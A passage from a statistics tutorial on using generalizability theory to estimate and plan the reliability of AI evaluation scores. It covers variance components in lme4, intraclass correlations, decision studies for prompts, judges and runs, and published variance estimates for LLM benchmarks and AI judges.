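library(lme4)
fit <- lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | feature) + (1 | corpus) +
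              (1 | feature:corpus), data = scores, REML = TRUE)
as.data.frame(VarCorr(fit))
```

The first 1 stands for μ. Each term in brackets gives every level of a grouping its own random deviation from μ, and lme4 adds the residual automatically. The last line lists the components, with their variances in the "vcov" column. If there is only one score per cell, the researcher has to leave out the feature:corpus term, because the residual already contains it.

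The two-facet model for judges needs seven terms:

```r
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | response) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | judge) +
       (1 | response:prompt) + (1 | response:judge) +
       (1 | prompt:judge) + (1 | response:prompt:judge),
     data = ratings, REML = TRUE)
```

For nested facets, (1 | seed/feature) is short for (1 | seed) + (1 | seed:feature). If a researcher writes (1 | feature) instead and numbers the features from 1 in every SAE, the program will treat feature 512 as the same object in all of them.

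A similar mistake is possible with runs. The example in *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, a guide to the R package aiEvalR for AI evaluation, crosses runs with everything else and simulates an effect that all first runs share. Runs should usually be nested in their cells, unless something links them across cells, such as all the first runs taking place on the same day.

To treat corpora as fixed, the researcher replaces (1 | corpus) with corpus, which estimates a separate average for each one. Programs then differ in the variance between features they report. Purdue University explains that some textbooks require each interaction to sum to zero over the fixed levels, while much software does not. Without this restriction, the feature component in the example is still 0.010. With it, the component is (0.30 − 0.02)/20 = 0.014, because it includes each feature's average interaction with these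 four corpora, which adds 0.016/4 = 0.004. The 0.014 is the variance of universe scores when the claim covers only those corpora. Statisticians don't fully agree on which version is better, so a report should state which one it used.

### Choosing an estimator

Solving the mean-square equations is the simplest method. It doesn't assume that effects follow a normal distribution, and a reader can check it by hand. It works best when every cell has the same number of scores. The University of South Carolina's *STAT 516 Lec 08* calls it deprecated because it can produce negative variance estimates.

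Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the non-negative variance components that make the observed scores most probable, assuming normally distributed effects. It is called "restricted" because it accounts for the overall average being estimated from the same data. Ordinary maximum likelihood doesn't, so it underestimates variances, as dividing by 4 instead of 3 does when computing the variance of four numbers. REML and the mean-square equations agree when every cell has the same number of scores and no estimate is negative, and they matched to three decimal places in the simulated judge ratings. REML is the better default when some cells have more scores than others.

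A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which component values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. This approach is most useful when a facet has few levels or when the researcher wants an interval for a ratio of components. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which tests language models under three families of prompts, computes its reliability coefficients from each posterior draw of the components, so the coefficients' intervals reflect uncertainty in all the components together. But with three or four levels, the prior largely determines how big the component could be, so researchers should show that their conclusion holds under a different reasonable prior.

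The bootstrap adds intervals to estimates made by another method. The researcher draws a new sample from the data with replacement, estimates the components again and repeats this many times. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), part of a Python package for AI evaluation, resamples the objects 2,000 times by default. Resampling objects works for the variance between objects when there are many of them. But resampling the 50 features would keep the same four corpora in every sample, so the interval for σ²(c) would leave out the uncertainty from the choice of corpora. Resampling the corpora has a different problem. Samples drawn with replacement from only four corpora often contain duplicates, which reduces the variance between corpora by a quarter on average.

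An estimator can't measure the variance from a source that the statistical model leaves out. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, describes a design with prompts, language models and repeated queries, but the variance components it reports come from a simpler statistical model whose only random effect is the combination of language model and prompt. These components show how much the combinations differ, but not whether the differences come from the language models or the prompts.

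Researchers sometimes drop a variance component that isn't statistically significant. The ordinary test is too strict because zero is the smallest value a variance can take. For a single component, the usual correction halves the p-value. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends asking instead whether including the component changes the conclusion. An interaction that lowers reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 matters, but a statistically significant one may not matter if it changes neither the ranking nor the reliability.

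### Negative estimates

Estimating a variance by subtraction can give a negative number, even though a true variance can't be negative. In an industrial example from Purdue University, three operators measured each of 20 parts twice. The mean square was 0.712 for the operator-by-part interaction and 0.992 for the residual, so the estimated interaction variance was (0.712 − 0.992)/2 = −0.14. REML estimated the interaction variance as zero and pooled the two sources, which lowered the residual variance estimate to 0.883.

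The estimated variance between objects is often zero or negative when the true variance is small. Li and Ni give an exact formula for how often this happens, assuming normal distributions and interchangeable repeats. With 11 objects, three repeats each and a true single-score reliability of 0.20, it happens in about 18% of studies.

Negative or near-zero estimates cause problems when researchers correct a correlation for noise, which they often do by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Li and Ni tried this on two measures of how hard images are for a classifier to learn, within each of 100 image classes. Some estimated reliabilities were as low as −0.06, and the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 classes, reaching about 24,000. Their remedy is to correct only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and to use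 the upper confidence bounds in the divisor instead of the estimates.

Software differs in how it handles negative estimates. *ICCDesign* (2026), an R package for reliability studies, reports negative intraclass correlations unchanged, while AIMS Foundations replaces negative components with zero. Replacing them with zero makes the average estimate too high, because it removes errors in only one direction. A sensible practice is to report the original estimate with its interval, and to use zero when projecting the reliability of a future design, as NCME describes.

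A negative estimate can also come from dependence between the repeats. Suppose a feature is active in only 100 passages of a corpus, and the researcher divides all 100 among five draws. A draw that gets many easy passages leaves fewer for the others, and the average of the five can't vary. The usual formula therefore subtracts noise that the average doesn't contain. But *Randomization-based models for experiments* (2013) cautions against reading every negative estimate this way, since small experiments often give a negative value by chance when the true component is just above zero.

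### Facets with three or four levels

Four corpora provide only three independent comparisons between corpora, however many features the researcher scores. If other noise is negligible, the standard error of a variance estimated from n prompts, seeds or corpora is about √(2/(n − 1)) times the variance. This is 82% of the variance when n is 4, 47% when n is 10 and 26% when n is 30.

The resulting intervals can be very wide. In the simulated judge ratings, the variance between four prompts was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996, and the variance between three judges was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Purdue University's estimate of the variance between the three operators is 0.015, with an interval from 0.002 to 270,781. The simpler interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate is much narrower, from −0.05 to 0.08, but it includes negative values, which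 are impossible for a variance, and relies on an approximation that needs many levels.

REML often returns exactly zero in these cases, which statisticians call a singular fit. *Fixed or random?*, a simulation study, found many singular fits when a grouping had few levels, even though the true variance was above zero. Discarding those fits made the remaining variance estimates more biased. A zero from four prompts is therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* found that having fewer than five levels could bias variance estimates but did not necessarily bias estimates of averages and slopes.

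The best remedy is to add more levels where that is easy. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* suggests six to ten checked wordings. If adding levels isn't possible, the researcher can treat the facet as fixed and narrow the claim, or use a Bayesian model. The documentation for lme4's *isSingular* function lists possible responses to a singular fit, including simpler models and priors that keep variances away from zero, but adds that statisticians have not agreed on one.

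Having few corpora makes the estimate of the interaction, σ²(fc), less imprecise than the estimate of σ²(c). In the 50-feature study, σ²(fc) has 147 degrees of freedom and a fairly narrow interval. This helps when ranking features, because a ranking depends on σ²(fc) and not on σ²(c). But the calculation assumes that the interaction is equally large on every corpus. If the four corpora are all edited prose, the interval may not hold for computer code.

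### Unequal and missing cells

When a judge's output is unreadable or a run crashes, the study loses scores and the mean-square equations no longer hold exactly. AIMS Foundations adjusts for unequal cells by using the harmonic mean of their sizes. For two cells with five scores and one score, the harmonic mean is 1.67, compared with an ordinary average of 3. The lower value reflects how much noisier the average is in the cell with one score. The software stops with an error if any cell is empty.

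REML can handle both problems. In the simulated judge ratings, deleting 3% of the scores at random changed each variance component by at most 0.001. West Virginia University also recommends maximum likelihood for unbalanced data, but warns that its intervals and tests rely on large-sample theory and most experiments are small.

However, scores are often missing for a reason. If a feature is never active in a corpus, there are no activating examples there to test its description on. The features with these empty cells are the ones that depend most on the corpus, so analyzing only the remaining cells will probably understate the interaction between feature and corpus. Researchers should report how many cells are empty and which objects they affect.

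### Binary scores

A right-or-wrong score adds its own noise. If a model has probability P of answering a question correctly, the score for a single answer has variance P(1 − P). Stanford AIMS Lab shows that the variance of the 0/1 scores is the variance of P plus the average of P(1 − P). The variance of P comes from models, questions and their interaction. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, P is 0 or 1 and P(1 − P) is zero, so all its unexpected successes and failures count as part of the interaction.

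The alternative is to analyze the log-odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], with a logistic model (glmer in lme4). Effects are additive on this scale, but the shares of variance differ from those for 0/1 scores. Suppose all questions are equally hard and the models' log-odds of a correct answer follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The usual formula for the log-odds scale sets the residual variance at π²/3 (about 3.29), so models account for 1/(1 + 3.29) = 23% of the variance. On the 0/1 scale, models account for only 17% of the variance if the average accuracy is 50%. If easier questions raise the average accuracy to 93%, that share falls to 7%, even though the models' log-odds vary as much as before.

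The scale used to estimate variance components should match the claim. Reporting percentages correct on a leaderboard, or planning how many questions to ask, requires components for the 0/1 scores. For medical trials, *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns against using log-odds estimates directly in sample size calculations. The log-odds scale is more useful for comparing how much models differ on easy and hard tests. According to *Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion*, the ICC on the log-odds scale is appropriate only if the yes-or-no outcome could reflect an underlying continuous quantity. That is plausible for whether a model solves a problem, but less so for whether its answer contains a forbidden word.

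On a 1-to-5 rating scale, the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab considers it usually defensible to treat such ratings as ordinary numbers if the scale has at least five roughly evenly spaced categories. Otherwise, a model that estimates the cut points between categories is safer.

### Forms of the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance due to stable differences between objects. It has several forms, which differ in which sources of variance are treated as error. Software uses two naming systems for these forms, one from Shrout and Fleiss and one from McGraw and Wong. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* compares the two. The values below are calculated from the variance components of the 50-feature study, for a design in which every feature gets one draw on each of four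 corpora.

| Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | All variation within a feature, with no separate corpus effect | 0.20 |
| ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1), absolute agreement | σ²(c) + σ²(fc) + σ²(d:fc) | 0.010/0.04808 = 0.21 |
| ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1), consistency | σ²(fc) + σ²(d:fc) | 0.010/0.046 = 0.22 |

Consistency is enough for ranking features, since a corpus that raises every score equally leaves the order unchanged. Absolute agreement is better when the score itself matters, such as when a researcher keeps only descriptions that score above 0.8. Forms with a k in place of the final 1 describe the average of k scores and divide the error variance by k. The consistency form for this average equals Cronbach's alpha.

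ICC(1) suits designs in which each feature has its own random set of corpora. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) show in *Intraclass correlation* that ICC(1) estimates neither agreement nor consistency when all objects share the same conditions and those conditions shift the scores. They recommend computing all three forms. Similar values, as in the table, suggest that shifts between conditions are small, while a consistency value well above the agreement value suggests that they are large.

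ICC(3,1) is easy to misread because textbooks associate it with fixed conditions. It still includes the whole interaction between features and corpora in the error term, even though, for a claim about four fixed corpora, each feature's average interaction with them is signal. The formula can't separate out that signal because, with only one score per cell, the interaction can't be distinguished from the residual.

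Readers also can't tell from the name of the ICC form which facet varied. If the researcher in the example had compared repeated draws from a single corpus, the feature-by-corpus interaction would have counted as a stable difference between features. The expected consistency ICC would then be (0.010 + 0.016)/0.046 = 0.57, compared with 0.22 across corpora.

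## Choosing how many prompts, seeds and corpora to run

The components from a G study describe a single score, such as one draw of examples for one feature on one corpus. Researchers usually report averages, and averaging shrinks some components more than others. A D study (D for "decision") uses the components to calculate how reliable an average would be under a planned design. It needs no new data, so a researcher can compare dozens of designs before running one.

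### Relative and absolute error

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, distinguish absolute error from relative error. Absolute error is the difference between an object's observed average and its universe score. Relative error is the same difference after subtracting from each score its average across all objects. A corpus that raises every feature's score by 0.05 adds to absolute error but not to relative error.

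Suppose every feature gets n′_d draws on each of n′_c corpora, where the primes mark planned numbers. The relative error variance, σ²(δ), and the absolute error variance, σ²(Δ), are

σ²(δ) = σ²(fc)/n′_c + σ²(d:fc)/(n′_c n′_d)

σ²(Δ) = σ²(c)/n′_c + σ²(δ).

The rule is to divide each component by the planned number of levels of every facet in its label. Each error variance has its own coefficient:

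generalizability coefficient: Eρ² = σ²(f)/[σ²(f) + σ²(δ)]

dependability coefficient: Φ = σ²(f)/[σ²(f) + σ²(Δ)].

The generalizability coefficient suits ranking objects or correlating their scores with something else, provided all the objects share the same corpora. The dependability coefficient (Φ) suits applying a threshold, because more descriptions will pass if the corpora are easy. Φ is also the right choice when the objects have different corpora or prompts, as in a comparison of scores from two papers.

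### Twenty scores per feature

In the 50-feature study, the components were 0.010 for features, 0.00208 for corpora, 0.016 for their interaction and 0.020 for draws. The table shows five ways to divide up each feature's 20 scores.

| Corpora × draws | σ²(δ) | Eρ² | Φ | σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 20 | 0.0170 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.138 |
| 2 × 10 | 0.0090 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 4 × 5 | 0.0050 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.074 |
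| 10 × 2 | 0.0026 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.053 |
| 20 × 1 | 0.0018 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.044 |

Variation between draws contributes 0.001 to the error in every row, because every row has 20 draws. The rest of σ²(δ) is the interaction, which only more corpora can reduce. With a single corpus, even an unlimited number of draws would give a coefficient of 0.010/0.026 = 0.38. Four corpora with one draw each would give 0.53, the same as two corpora with ten draws each, with a fifth as many scores.

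Classical test theory doesn't distinguish between these designs. Under its Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k scores, each with reliability R, has a reliability of kR/[1 + (k − 1)R]. With R = 0.22 and k = 20, this is 0.85, which is right if the scores come from 20 corpora but far too high if they all come from one, because the formula divides all the error by 20. Brennan shows the same problem in the essay example. Spearman–Brown predicts that doubling the number of essay prompts will raise the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.85, but the D study gives 0.82, because extra prompts don't reduce disagreement between raters about particular people.

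When scores are compared with a cutoff, σ(Δ) is often more informative than either coefficient. For example, if a description has a universe score of 0.85, the cutoff is 0.80 and errors follow a normal distribution, a researcher would wrongly reject the description 36% of the time with one corpus and 20 draws, 25% of the time with four corpora and five draws, and 13% of the time with 20 corpora.

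Shavelson and Webb describe a version of Φ for a cutoff λ, which adds the squared distance between the cutoff and the population mean μ to the signal:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(f) + (μ − λ)²]/[σ²(f) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)].

If the average description scores 0.70 and the researcher uses four corpora with five draws, Φ(λ) is 0.78 for a cutoff of 0.80 and 0.90 for a cutoff of 0.50. But Φ(λ) for the lower cutoff would still be 0.88 if all the features had the same universe score, because they would all be well above the cutoff. Shavelson and Webb consider the probabilities of wrongly passing and wrongly failing an object more important than Φ(λ) when the purpose is to sort objects into two groups.

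### The average over all features

Papers often report one number for a whole SAE, the average score of its features. Its error variance has a different formula, because the features are now a sample too:

σ²(X̄) = σ²(f)/n′_f + σ²(c)/n′_c + σ²(fc)/(n′_f n′_c) + σ²(d:fc)/(n′_f n′_c n′_d).

The usual error bar is calculated from the spread of the 50 feature averages. With one corpus and 20 draws, their variance is 0.010 + 0.016 + 0.001 = 0.027, so the standard error is √(0.027/50), or about 0.023. The full formula gives 0.051. The smaller figure omits σ²(c) because the corpus shifts all the feature averages together, which doesn't change the spread between them. A nominal 95% interval based on the smaller figure would contain the true average only about 63% of the time.

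Scoring more features makes this worse. With 500 features and one corpus, the usual standard error falls to 0.007 but the full one falls only to 0.046, so an interval based on the usual one would contain the true average about a quarter of the time. With 50 features again and the same 20 scores divided among four corpora, the full standard error is 0.029.

σ²(c) was the smallest of the four components, but for the average over features it is the largest source of error.

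### Repeated runs and AI judges

The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* works through a D study for AI judges, using the simulated ratings from the previous section. These ratings come from a statistical model with known variances, not from a language model, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how reliable real judges are.

The tutorial first checks whether a judge gives the same ratings when it repeats the task with the same prompt, and most studies stop there. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was computed across five runs for each of the 12 combinations of prompt and judge. It ranged from .91 to .94, with a median of .93. But the generalizability coefficient for one rating was only .74 when both prompts and judges were treated as random.

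The two figures differ because a judge's particular opinion of a response recurs in every run. Here a is the response, p the prompt and j the judge. The components σ²(ap), σ²(aj) and σ²(apj) are signal in the agreement between runs, which is (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072)/1.475 = .93, but error in the generalizability coefficient.

| Prompts × judges × runs | Ratings per response | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
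| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | .87 | .82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 | .91 | .87 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 | .91 |

Repeating runs improves reliability the least here. Five runs of one judge raise it less than one run each of three judges, and the coefficient for a single judge and prompt could never exceed .80, no matter how many runs the researcher added.

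Treating the three judges as fixed raises the coefficient for four prompts and one run from .93 to .98, and Φ from .90 to .96. The ratings are the same, but σ²(aj)/3 moves from the error variance to the universe-score variance, and the result applies only to these three judges.

The simulated judges also favor longer responses more than human raters do, a bias that can't be detected from any of these figures. The average of the 12 ratings still passes the usual checks, since it correlates at .88 with the average human rating and the two means are almost equal. But for each standard deviation of length (9.5 words), the judges' ratings rise by 0.23 points relative to the human ones. All the judges share this preference under all the prompts, so the variance it creates goes into σ²(a) and makes the ratings look more reliable. The tutorial finds the bias by regressing the difference between judge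 and human ratings on length, which requires human ratings and a guess about what the bias might be.

Some evidence from real essay scores suggests that consistency among AI raters can mislead. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that AI raters varied less than human raters but had lower generalizability coefficients with the same numbers of raters and tasks. The study also shows how one facet can substitute for another. Adding a second human rater reduced the number of essay prompts needed per task type to reach the target reliability from at least four to two.

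### Comparing two systems

Many studies only need to know whether one system beats another. Suppose models A and B answer the same n_i questions under the same n_p prompts, with n_r runs of each. In the design r:(m × i × p), the difference between their average scores is

X̄_A − X̄_B = (ν_A − ν_B) + (ν̄_Ai − ν̄_Bi) + (ν̄_Ap − ν̄_Bp) + (ν̄_Aip − ν̄_Bip) + (ν̄_r:Aip − ν̄_r:Bip),

where bars mark averages over the questions, prompts and runs. The effects of questions (ν_i), prompts (ν_p) and their combinations (ν_ip) are in both averages, so they cancel. Each remaining bracket after the first is the difference between two independent errors with equal variances, which doubles the variance:

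error variance = 2[σ²(mi)/n_i + σ²(mp)/n_p + σ²(mip)/(n_i n_p) + σ²(r:mip)/(n_i n_p n_r)].

This is 2σ²(δ). If each model had its own questions and prompts, nothing would cancel and the error variance would be 2σ²(Δ).

Miller shows that pairing two models' scores question by question lowers the variance of the difference between their mean scores. The reduction is twice the covariance between the models' expected scores, divided by the number of questions. This covariance is positive when the models find the same questions hard. Pairing needs no extra data, so Miller recommends paired tests wherever possible.

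A paired test over questions still leaves out σ²(mp), the variance that arises when a prompt's wording suits one model better than the other. In an invented example, the variance components, in squared percentage points, are 900 for questions, 300 for model × question, 50 for question × prompt, 150 for the three-way interaction and 700 for runs, but only 3 for prompts and 2 for model × prompt.

| Design, one run per model | Answers per model | Standard error of the difference |
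|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of 1,000 questions, separate prompts | 1,000 | 3.8 points |
| Same 1,000 questions, same prompt | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| Same 1,000 questions, 200 under each of five prompts | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| Same 1,000 questions, all under each of five prompts | 5,000 | 1.3 points |

With one shared prompt, a paired test would give a standard error of 1.5 points, when the true figure is 2.5. Dividing the questions among five prompts lowers the true figure to 1.8 with no extra answers, as long as both models get each question with the same prompt. The researcher then has to compute the standard error either from the five prompt-level differences, which gives a rough estimate, or from variance components estimated in a pilot.

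Once pairing has canceled the effects that two models share, random variation in individual answers can be a large part of the remaining noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this to be typical when comparing pairs of language models on tests with right and wrong answers. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points between two models that each score about 50%, if each model is run once and the analysis is unpaired. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

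So extra runs can be worthwhile in a paired comparison even though they did little for the simulated judges. With one prompt, they add little once σ²(r:mip)/n_r is small compared with σ²(mi) + σ²(mip). In Miller's example, a single model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the average by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

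Training seeds need separate treatment because, as Wang points out, one seed can affect many questions at once, while the randomness in sampled answers is independent across questions. When two training methods are compared, seeds are nested within methods, so they add error variance to the difference equal to twice the between-seed variance divided by the number of seeds per method. Neither pairing nor adding questions reduces this term. If retraining changes a model's accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point, a comparison of one model per method has a standard error of at least 1.4 points. Using five models per method would lower that minimum to 0.6 points.

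### Setting a budget

Twenty corpora with one draw each is the best design in the earlier table only if corpora are free. Finding a corpus, cleaning it and running the model over it to collect activations may cost far more than scoring another draw. Suppose each corpus costs C_c to prepare and each draw costs C_d to score for all the features. A study with n_c corpora then costs n_c(C_c + n_d C_d). Multiplying this by the error variance removes n_c, and minimizing the product gives the best number of draws per corpus:

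n_d = √[(C_c/C_d) × σ²(d:fc)/σ²(fc)].

Headrick and Zumbo (2005) credit Brooks with deriving, in 1955, the optimal number of subsamples under a budget. In the 50-feature study, the ratio of the two components is 0.020/0.016 = 1.25. If a corpus uses as much of the budget as 20 draws, the best number of draws per corpus is √(20 × 1.25) = 5. A budget equivalent to 100 draws then covers four corpora with five draws each, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. Two corpora with 30 draws each would use the same budget and give 0.55.

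The best number of draws per corpus depends on the researcher's goal as well as the costs. If the goal is to estimate the average over all 50 features, σ²(fc) in the formula becomes σ²(c) + σ²(fc)/50 and σ²(d:fc) becomes σ²(d:fc)/50. The best number then falls to about two, which leaves more money for corpora.

*Alternative solutions for optimization problems in generalizability theory* (1991) gives the total cost of a design with two crossed facets as c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + c₁₂n₁n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of levels, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of one level of each facet, and c₁₂ is the cost of observing every object once. Because n₁ and n₂ must be whole numbers, the simplest method is to list every design within the budget and calculate its coefficient.

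For example, suppose writing and checking a prompt costs $100, setting up a judge costs $40, and having a judge rate all the responses once under one prompt costs $10. With $500 and the simulated judges' components, two prompts with five judges (.94) is the best choice, ahead of one prompt with eight judges (.92) and three prompts with two judges (.90).

### How large a pilot should be

The variance components usually come from a pilot study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recommends a small crossed pilot that varies the factors that will vary in actual use. The pilot's minimum size depends on which component matters most.

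In simulations reviewed by Shavelson and Webb, Smith found that stable estimates for a facet needed at least eight levels of it, and that estimates of the variance between objects had large errors with fewer than 800 observations in total. A pilot with 50 features, eight corpora and two draws per cell meets both conditions with exactly 800 scores. That is 200 fewer than in the study with four corpora and five draws, yet the standard error of σ²(c) would fall from about 97% to 67% of the component's value. Two draws per cell are enough here because 50 features on eight corpora give 400 degrees of freedom for the residual.

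Smith also suggested replacing one large crossed study with several small ones to get more stable estimates. Together, the small studies would have the same number of observations as the large one, and each would include many levels of one or a few facets. Shavelson and Webb question whether results from such narrow studies can be combined to describe the broader set of conditions. For instance, a study that varies only prompts or only judges can't reveal an interaction between the two.

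A pilot can give a more precise estimate of run-to-run noise if the variance between runs is computed separately for each question and then averaged over questions, as Wang recommends. Researchers often compute the overall score of each run instead and take the variance of those few scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this usual estimate was about 500 times that of the per-question estimate.

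### How far to trust a projection

A projected coefficient is uncertain because the variance components it is computed from are estimates. The 50-feature study's own design has an estimated coefficient of 0.67, which equals 1 − MS(fc)/MS(f), and the F distribution gives a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 0.80. For 20 corpora, the projected coefficient is 0.85, but it would be 0.77 if σ²(f) were at the bottom of its interval (0.006) and 0.92 if it were at the top (0.020). More corpora would help in either case, so the choice of design is less uncertain than the projected coefficient.

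Projections for the average over features are much less reliable, because they depend on σ²(c), which the study estimated from four corpora with an interval of 0.0006 to 0.07. With four corpora and five draws, the ends of that interval give standard errors of 0.021 and 0.13, compared with the projected 0.029. A study planned around 0.029 could therefore have an error bar more than four times as wide as expected. It makes sense to plan with a value from the upper part of the interval, and to estimate the components again from the main study before reporting its precision.

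These intervals also assume that new prompts, seeds or corpora resemble the old ones. If the claim is about text in general, the projected coefficient of 0.85 would not apply to 20 samples of encyclopedia text.

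## Sources of error in evaluation scores

The D studies in the previous section mostly used invented or simulated variance components. Several researchers have estimated components for real evaluations, and the largest source of error varies by type of task. Published error bars, where they exist, usually cover only the error from the choice of questions.

### Error from the choice of questions

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger set. A model's average score then varies for two reasons. Some questions are harder for the model than others, and the model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller's methods cover both, and also handle paired comparisons and grouped questions, such as several about one passage. They don't measure variation from the instruction wording, the judge or the training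 seed, which are the same for all the scores.

Many rankings are in doubt even when the error bar accounts only for the choice of questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. The higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant in 391 of the pairs, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

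Many benchmarks don't report this error at all. Messing surveyed 13 benchmarks and annotation studies and found no error bars for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, or for SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks. A few, such as the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, reported the error from sampling questions or votes. None separated the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions.

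### Error from AI judges

Messing estimated these missing components for several kinds of evaluation. The safety study used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 types of hazard, such as hate speech and self-harm. Four models answered the prompts, which gave 141 items (pairs of a prompt and one model's answer) after Messing dropped three refusals. Three other language models each judged whether every answer was safe, eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 judgments cost about $12.

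The judges called 94% of the answers safe and agreed on most of them. But the interaction between item and judge accounted for 43.9% of the total variance, because the judges disagreed about which answers were unsafe. Random variation between runs contributed about 28%, differences between items about 18%, and prompt wording and temperature less than 5% each. The interaction's share stayed between 33% and 45% when Messing left out each judge in turn, so no single unusual judge was responsible.

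Messing projected how changes to the evaluation design would affect the error in the overall percentage of safe answers. Doubling the number of items would cut the error variance by 38.7%, while using one judge instead of three would raise it by 106%. Adding five runs would make almost no difference. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost.

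The 43.9% figure is less certain than the conclusion that judges matter. On the logit scale, the same interaction accounts for 87% of the variance, because small differences between probabilities near 100% become large differences in log-odds. The share also depends on the choice of judges. In a separate check, it was 60.6% for three closed frontier models, 28.3% for three open-weight models and 23.8% for the original mixture.

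The design also can't show how judges affect a ranking of the four models that wrote the answers. If a judge favors one model's style, that preference affects the scores of all that model's answers, and adding items won't remove it. Messing's analysis includes this effect in the item-by-judge interaction and treats it as if it averaged out over items.

### The scoring method changes the main source of error

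In another of Messing's studies, three judges assessed the political ideology of 150 model-written answers. The design again used five prompts, three temperatures and eight replications, for 54,000 calls per scoring method. When the judges rated each answer from 1 to 5, stable differences between answers on the same topic accounted for 72.4% of the variance and the item-by-judge interaction for 12.8%.

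When the judges compared answers in pairs, the interaction rose to 29.7%, and another 20.7% came from overall differences between judges. Depending on the prompt and temperature, Claude Haiku chose the first answer 5–15% of the time, GPT-4o 22–34% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55–71%, so an average would not describe any of the judges. Part of the problem was that the judges preferred the second answer, which they still chose 66% of the time after Messing balanced the order.

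Averaging over several judges can improve accuracy as well as precision. Messing tested this on 50 answers about state institutions, using the majority view of nine people as the standard. Single combinations of prompt, judge and temperature agreed with the majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80.2% agreement, a higher rate than 73% of the single combinations achieved. Some single combinations did better, but a researcher could have identified them only by collecting human judgments first.

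Averaging scores from several judges can't correct an error that they all share. *Knowledge without Wisdom* had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the students later learned. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and combining their ratings often made them match the learning gains less well.

The study then divided up the squared difference between ratings and learning gains. The choice of model accounted for 7%, the choice of prompt for 2% and their interaction for another 2%. Interactions involving particular transcripts were much larger, such as the 19% that came from models erring differently on particular combinations of transcript and rubric item. A user therefore couldn't fix most of the error by finding a better model or prompt. The prompt estimate is very rough, with an interval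 from 0 to 58%. The shares also aren't comparable with Messing's, which describe variation in the scores themselves rather than their mismatch with an outside measure.

### Questions with an answer key

A judge is unnecessary when a program can check answers against a key. Messing studied this case with 200 MMLU questions, three models, five prompts, three temperatures and eight replications, for a total of 72,000 calls.

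| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between questions in the same category | 43.4% |
| Model × question | 20.6% |
| Variation between runs | 19.8% |
| Question × prompt | 7.6% |
| Differences between categories | 6.2% |
| Model × prompt | 1.5% |
| Prompt | 0.5% |
| Model | 0.5% |

These shares describe a single answer, and averaging changes them. Suppose an evaluator compares models on the same 200 questions with one prompt and one run. The general difficulty of the questions cancels out. The model-by-question and run-to-run components shrink by a factor of 200, but the model-by-prompt component doesn't shrink. It then makes up almost 90% of the error variance in the comparison and is larger than the variance between the three models' true accuracies. This estimate is rough because it is based on three models and five prompts, and wording had little effect on two of the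 models.

The same reasoning explains Messing's budget experiment, which simulated three ways of spending a fixed number of calls:

- One prompt and three runs per question wasted two thirds of the calls on repeats that added little.
- One prompt and one run per question worked better at first, but stopped improving once it had used all 200 questions.
- A plan based on the variance components also added questions first, then switched to new prompts when the questions ran out. It halved the error at the same cost.

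An evaluator who already runs a whole benchmark has no more questions to add, so any further calls should use other prompts. The improvement would be smaller for someone who could still add questions. The planned design's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, so they were somewhat wider than necessary. The other intervals contained it 91–93% of the time.

### How often the usual intervals fail

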